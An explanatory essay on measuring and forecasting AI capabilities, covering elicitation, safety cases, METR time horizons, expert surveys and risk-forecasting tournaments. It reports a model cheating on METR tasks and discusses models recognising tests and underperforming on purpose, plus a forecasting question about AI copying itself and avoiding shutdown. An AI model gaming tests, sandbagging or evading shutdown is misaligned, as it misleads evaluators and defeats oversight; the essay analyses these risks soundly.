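When testers want to show that a model lacks an ability, their result also depends on how well they elicit it. A model that fails every time may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have found the instructions, tools or working time it needed. Astra's score depended heavily on the harness even in games that its developers *wanted* it to win, so we should be careful about inferring that a dangerous ability is absent because a small team could not find it in a few weeks. More trials with the same set-up don't solve this problem, because they only give a more precise estimate of what the model does in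 that set-up.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Recognising a test doesn't mean behaving differently in it, but the possibility undermines any argument that a failure won't happen in use because it never happened in testing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced the exhaust gases only during them. However many times regulators repeated the standard laboratory test, the cars would have passed. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model might learn to act differently in tests without anyone intending it.

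All this makes a clean result weaker, but not worthless. A team that tried hard for months and failed has shown at least that the ability isn't easy to find. A success needs no such qualification, because it shows directly that the model has the ability.

### A trial that both sides can cite

Developers could avoid some of these problems by studying people instead of models. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted biology lab work, some with AI help and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without.

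Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can cite this study as the best kind of evidence available. The researchers measured what people did in a laboratory, not how a model answered exam questions, and the group with AI did slightly worse.

But the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, which would nearly double the rate of success. The trial found no effect, but with about 76 people in each group, it had little chance of detecting a true doubling. It would have needed about 320 in each group for an 80% chance.

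Those who worry about AI can cite another figure from the same trial. The researchers combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data because it includes the successes of people who completed only some of the tasks. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and such post-hoc analyses deserve less trust because there are many ways to analyze the data and some will look interesting by luck. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no effect.

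Both readings are accurate. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect, such as AI making novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task. It provides little evidence about whether AI makes them 1.5 times as likely to succeed or has no effect. People who disagree about the trial may therefore disagree about how large an effect must be to matter, and they could agree on that threshold before the next trial.

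The result has two other limits, whatever that number is. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is only weak evidence about newer ones. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If AI turned failure into success for one novice in fifty, there is about a one in five chance that a group of 76 would include no such person.

### "Cannot rule out" and the burden of proof

Large AI developers publish policies that name certain dangerous abilities and promise stricter protections for any model that has them. Testing may show that a model has such an ability, give good grounds to think that it doesn't, or do neither. When a developer says that it "cannot rule out" the ability, it means that the tests did not settle the question either way. The phrase describes the evidence, though readers often take it as a confession that the model is dangerous or as a lawyer's disclaimer.

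Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. It explained that it could no longer clearly rule out that need, as it had for earlier models. Under such a policy, anyone who claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability has to show it, and if nobody can, the developer acts as if the ability were present. If a developer instead added protections only after someone had proved the danger, an inconclusive test would count in favour of releasing the model without them.

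Kalra and Paddock made the same choice. They started from the assumption that driverless cars are no safer than people and asked how many miles of driving it would take to reject it. They acknowledged that if the cars really are safer, demanding proof keeps them off the road while people die in ordinary crashes. They also described a softer test, which would require only that the cars be at most slightly worse than people.

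Which side should bear the burden of proof depends on how much each mistake would cost. Suppose that unnecessary protections would cost a developer and its users \$1 million, and that leaving out necessary ones would cause \$1 billion of harm. If the protections work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model needs them is above one in a thousand, so it makes sense to add them without proof that they are needed. When the two mistakes would cost about the same, it makes more sense to act on whichever conclusion is more likely.

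There are reasonable complaints about the phrase. It fits a 1% chance as well as a 60% chance, so it gives the public little information. Taken literally, it applies to every model, because no finite number of tests rules anything out completely. A developer therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, and if it doesn't state that threshold in advance, outsiders can't check whether it applied the same standard to a model it was eager to release. The burden also shifts only for the first question, whether a model needs protections. The developer still has to show that the protections are good enough, which is another claim that something will not happen.

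### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries answer such questions with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide a main claim into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Waymo decides whether its cars are ready for the road using a safety case whose main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company groups the possible hazards by kind, sets a standard for each, and checks the evidence against those standards before it releases the software. Crash statistics collected after the release help show whether the reasoning was sound.

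For a language model, the main claim might be that releasing it won't give novices serious help with a certain kind of harm. One way to support this is to argue that the model lacks the ability to give such help. The case would then need at least three smaller claims: that the model failed the relevant tests, that the testers got close to its best performance, and that it did not deliberately underperform after recognising that it was being tested. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes other arguments for models that do have dangerous abilities, for example that outside controls would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

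Laying out the argument this way shows where it is weak, though it doesn't make any of the claims easier to prove. It can reveal, for example, that nothing in a long list of test results supports the claim about elicitation. It also shows how doubts add up. If a conclusion needs four independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. The loss of a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, supports her objection. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had treated the document as paperwork.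 They had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and relied on that record instead of searching for hazards.

Defenders of safety cases can answer that this one was bad, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders something to criticize. This is a good answer if outsiders have the time, access and independence to do so, and if the developer has to respond. Waymo can also check its argument against its record over the next hundred million miles. An AI developer can do the same for common harms, such as false medical claims, but it can't wait for a record of harms so serious that even one case would be too many. For those harms, the criticism has to come before release.

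## When AI will match human experts: the forecasts and their record

Nobody has yet built the systems that forecasts of when AI will match human experts are about, so there are no trials to rely on. People extend a measured trend, survey researchers, or turn to forecasters with a track record that others can score. By autumn 2026, enough of these forecasts had reached their dates to compare them with what happened.

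### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is in the time horizons of AI models, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR first times people on its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR paid testers extra for speed or success, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method. Testers failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one tester takes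 one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. We can write it as

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the formula gives one half.

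A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two values imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, and on the same curve the horizon at 95% would be about two minutes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%.

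In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin is even more critical of the method but notes that the 80% horizon has been rising at a similar rate. If so, a stricter standard delays when models reach a given task length without changing the trend. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about 3.4 doublings longer than its 80% horizon, which amounts to a delay of more than a year if horizons double every four months.

### Extending the line to a month

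METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it measured in early 2026, at no less than 16 hours, or two working days. Suppose we want to know when a model will reach a working month of 167 hours. The number of doublings is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4$$

and the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach a month |
|---|---|---|
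| 89 days | METR's estimate for models since 2024 | about 10 months |
| 4 months | The pace in more recent accounts | about 13.5 months |
| 207 days | Close to the seven months METR first reported | about 23 months |

Counting from early 2026, this gives dates from around the end of that year to early 2028. The dates also depend on the choice of tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added longer tasks and measured 14 models again. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with 109 on the older set. At 109 days, reaching a time horizon of one month takes about 12 months instead of 10.

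All of these calculations assume a steady pace. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times a year before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing budgets, and that this spending can grow much faster than the whole budget only until it makes up a large part of the total.

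AI could also speed up its own development, which would shorten the doubling time. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If a similar speed-up halved a four-month doubling time, the step to month-long tasks would take less than seven months.

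This is more expert testimony than published evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most useful. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look like a bigger change. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The result still surprised some specialists. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

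### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon is easiest to measure when the tasks include some that the model can do and some that it can't. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set took people 16 hours or more. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than the step from 16 hours to a month. A trend fitted to many models is less uncertain than the estimate for any one model, but an apparent acceleration often depends on the last few points, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real.

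When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks, so the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Scoring of attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

If the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours and horizons double every four months, a month-long horizon is more than 15 months away, but if it is 270 hours, the model has already passed that point. Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it couldn't have done those tasks honestly. Leaving them out is no more reliable, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, and the remaining tasks would then be too easy. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

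METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

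### From test tasks to real work

METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can do anything a person can do in two hours. Its tasks are self-contained, so their lengths are closer to the time a new hire or freelancer would need than to the time needed by someone who already knows the project. Witkin adds that a program scores every task in the original set, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of opinion. None of those tasks involve working with or against others, and few penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group.

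In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their own companies. Naam uses these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that the models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks. People who extend METR's trend using a general index of ability get task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

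Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. A constant gap wouldn't matter much in the long run. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would be some 20 months behind the tests. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A growing gap would be a serious problem for the extrapolation, but OpenAI's data alone can't settle whether the gap is growing, because researchers choose which tasks to give a model. If they choose harder tasks as models improve, the success rate at a given task length can stay flat while ability rises.

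AI models have also had modest results on other tests of realistic work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

METR has also compared how much improvement people and AI produce for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about \$2,500 worth of human work. Six AI models started from an already well-tuned version, with up to \$10,000 each per run. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two others turned out to be noise. METR estimated that AI gives better value than people only up to a budget of between \$0 and \$3,300, depending on the model. This is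 only one task, and the human cost is a rough estimate, but the measure doesn't depend on finding ever longer tasks.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys avoid the question of what a test measures by collecting researchers' predicted dates instead. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence, the milestone behind the series' best-known number, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This only has to be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. In a separate question, researchers estimated when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

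| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest survey, the dates in the two columns are 56 years apart. They should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task a surgeon does, it is hard to see what remains of the surgeon's job.

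Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They point out that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have said when they expected machines to replace workers, although the question was about when machines could.

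Forecasts change even when the same question is worded differently. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance after fixed periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, respondents who named years put the 50% date for every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date gives the two equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

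To get one date from all these answers, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. Each curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers exactly. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

For the latest survey, published in September 2026, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 people answered, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. These employees see new models first, but they also have a financial interest in them.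 The answers were well over a year old when they were published.

A low response rate matters if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, and a reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored it. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes some kinds of bias less likely, but within each group, the people who answered may still hold different opinions from those who didn't.

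The change between surveys is better evidence than any single date. AI Impacts kept the definition the same, so the date for every task can't have moved 17 years closer between 2022 and 2024 because of the wording. The survey expanded from two venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Researchers changed their minds, but their new dates could still be wrong.

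### Panels, scenarios and Metaculus

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks the same group of experts many of its questions over several years. It compares their answers with those of the public and of superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate records on past questions, usually geopolitical ones. Many of the questions have near deadlines, so others can score the answers.

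The experts disagree widely about whether AI will soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025, a quarter of them put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

Some panel results are also easy to misread. To avoid arguments over whether a vague scenario has come true, LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" course. The average answer was 23%. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a critic objected. The two can differ widely. If everyone were sure that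 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest a slower scenario, the chance of a majority for "rapid" would be zero.

In June 2026 the institute published the panel's dates for AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median panelist put the chance that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then at 80%. Without that condition, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and the date by which they give it a 50% chance would be later.

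Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from anyone and scores them, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026 its forecasters predicted "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. The weaker system has to pass tests that include school mathematics, an old video game, and a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. The stronger one faces a longer and more hostile conversation and also has to assemble a model car. Checklists like these make it easier to agree on whether a forecast has come true. But a system could pass all the tests without matching experts at their work, so the 2032 date is compatible with the panel's 2050.

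In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI systems that take over AI research. The story used the dates its forecasters considered most likely, which were earlier than their medians. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until 2029. A reader who mistakes the story's dates for medians will think the forecasters expected everything sooner than they did.

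Company leaders usually give their forecasts in interviews, and their forecasts can change quickly. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he was saying two to three. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

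### The forecasts that have come due

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, where he was a panelist.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
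|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: \$90 billion by the end of 2026 | \$100 billion by July 2026 |

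Todd's two forecasts were higher than those of most panelists, so most panelists were even further off on the benchmarks. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, and events moved at 70–90% of the pace in its story. But it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning \$38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about \$65 billion.

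The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, and Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Confirming it may take several years, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

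Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and there has been none. Todd had written that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. People who called themselves sceptics could therefore have been right to expect little change in daily life but wrong to expect models to improve slowly.

Several of the misses in the table have the same cause. Progress sped up after 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so several of them were too low. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%, so a test with very low scores can soon be nearly solved.

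A count of famous predictions suggests almost the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 11 bold public claims by September and settled five, four of which had missed. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

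With only five settled claims, a hit rate of 20% means little. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, and they are far from random because the site looks for the loudest predictions. The hit rate also depends on how the site grades claims. Hinton predicted how well software would read scans, but the site graded him on whether radiologists lost their jobs. The number of radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so he was clearly wrong to say that people should stop training them, but that increase doesn't show how the software compares with a radiologist on a given scan.

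The date of the count affects both verdicts. Scores and revenues have mostly been rising, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in April but can't prove too high until the year is over. A count made in October will therefore find forecasts that were too low before it finds any that were too high. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was \$225 billion, and he thinks it may turn out too high. The date has the opposite effect on the famous predictions, because a predicted breakthrough can fail to arrive on time only once its deadline has passed, so the first predictions to fail are those that promised results soonest.

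The two records agree more than their headlines suggest. Three of the four failed predictions came from heads of AI companies, the one group Todd found too optimistic. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that people would have done well to expect whatever these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18. But he mostly scored predictions about abilities and revenue. Musk's claim went far beyond either, and Hinton's would have been wrong even with a few more months. Anyone who quotes a forecaster's record should therefore say which predictions it includes and who chose them.

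### Researchers who say AGI is already here

Some researchers think the event being forecast has already happened. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers in the first days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 23 of them (22.3%) said AGI exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible.

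In the same survey, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% hold both views. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. A forecast based on METR's trend can't represent that view, because it assumes that progress will continue at the rate measured so far.

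A self-selected sample of only 103 can't show what the whole field thinks. But the definition probably explains much of the difference from the AI Impacts dates. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a *wide range* of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. AI Impacts asked about *every* task, and its 2023 survey included one that researchers put 17 years away, installing the electrical wiring in a new house. A system that can't do that could still count as AGI under the Cybernews definition.

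## Organised attempts to make disagreeing experts converge

Experts can disagree widely even when they answer the same question with the same definition. The best-studied case is whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly brought together people who disagree about this and recorded whether any changed their minds.

### The tournament of 2022

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people whose predictions come true. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that this works poorly for risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers, because the feedback comes far too late. They proposed also rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Someone who has to guess what a careful group thinks about the year 2100 has a reason to think carefully about it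 herself. However, this method rewards whoever predicts the group best, even if the group is wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute used rewards of this kind in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and reasons. Participants could revise their answers throughout and could win prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

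The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results. These are the median answers on AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion hardly changed the gap. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading one another.

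### Scoring the short-run questions

The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters, though neither group did well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three benchmarks and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the results that occurred a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. For a gold medal by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Todd's later review also found that the experts did better. The participants were not cautious about all technology,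 since they overestimated how fast some climate technologies would improve.

The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate forecasters were and how worried they were, so accuracy gives outsiders no clear reason to prefer one side.

This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen three years ahead may have little to do with skill at predicting events at the end of the century. Underestimating progress is also a different mistake from underestimating danger, since a superforecaster could be wrong about how soon AI would win a gold medal and still be right that people will keep it under control. The institute plans to repeat the comparison when the questions about 2030 resolve.

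### Looking for questions that would change minds

The tournament covered many risks, so its participants may not have had enough time to work through the arguments about AI. The institute therefore ran a second project on AI alone, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people because their views were far apart. The 11 in the "concerned" group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The "sceptical" group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists.

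They spent eight weeks on the project. These were their median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The two groups moved slightly towards each other, but many participants said the arguments they heard were not the reason. Since the institute picked people with extreme views, the numbers don't show what a typical expert thinks.

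The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger question. In this project, the answer to a crux had to be known by 2030. For each possible crux, a participant estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes", and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it was. The researchers could then work out how much the participant expected the answer to change her view, which they called the value of information.

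In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, Eve puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but such an attack would not change her 3% estimate. The question of whether it will happen therefore has no value for her as a crux, however much she cares about cyberattacks.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20.

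### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

Part of the explanation is a rule that anyone's probabilities have to obey. If $q$ is the chance of a "yes", a person's present estimate $p$ must be the weighted average of the estimates she would have after each answer:

$$p = q\,p_{\text{yes}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{no}}$$

A participant can expect to change her mind, but if she expects to change it in a particular direction, she should have done so already. Suppose a concerned participant gives the crux a 40% chance of a "yes" and a sceptic gives it 10%.

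| | Now | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant's risk estimate | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Sceptic's risk estimate | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.05% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 25.45 | 15.95 |

A "yes" raises both estimates but widens the gap, because the concerned participant moves further. The sceptic thinks a "no" is likely, so he expects the gap to shrink to 16.9 points on average, while the concerned participant expects it to stay at about 19.8. If they gave the crux the same chance of a "yes", both would expect the average gap to stay at exactly 19.9. So unless an answer could reverse which of them has the higher estimate, two people can expect a short-run question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is.

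Whether a "yes" brings the two participants closer also depends on how the gap is measured. In the example, the concerned participant's estimate is 200 times the sceptic's at first and about 47 times after a "yes". The ratio shrinks considerably, although the gap in percentage points grows.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the real groups mostly agreed about the next few years, which is why the groups had so few good cruxes. The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against two, that participants had not engaged with or understood the other side and that participants expected different things in the near term. The evidence was better for the other two, that participants had different expectations about the long run and different basic views of how the world works.

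The two groups disagreed less about the long run. The researchers asked how likely extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being was within the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many sceptics therefore think advanced AI could be harmful, but they expect change to take longer, giving people more time to notice problems and respond.

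Cruxes can also be ambiguous. A reader of the summary couldn't tell what the question about self-copying AI required. The system might only need to run several copies that restart one another, or it might need to break into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought far harder for a model that needs specialised hardware. Unless the two sides settle such details in advance, they could disagree in 2029 about whether the answer is "yes".

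### Who has to prove what

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, presents the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. One limit is that the groups disagreed about the right starting point before considering any particular evidence.

The sceptics thought that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to prove it, because people have often predicted the end of the world and large changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect. The concerned group thought that building machines more capable than people is itself so unusual that past frequencies are a poor guide to how it will go. In their view, anyone who claims it will go well has at least as much to prove.

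Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the chance of extinction per century at 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That is very close to the sceptics' estimate. But the record only covers dangers that were present all along, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and not machines that could outperform people at most things. It also could not have included our own extinction, because we would not be here to examine it.

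This weakens the case for 0.1% but doesn't justify 20%. To reach 20%, the concerned group has to argue that people will build such systems this century, that the systems will have harmful aims, and that nobody will stop them, and sceptics can question each step. Neither starting point is obviously unreasonable, and no question that resolves by 2030 is likely to show which is better.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

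A more informal attempt involved the AI Futures Project and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had published conflicting essays in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a story in which AI takes over AI research, leading to radical change within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At first the two sides argued in public. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argued against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why they thought a middle ground was hard to find.

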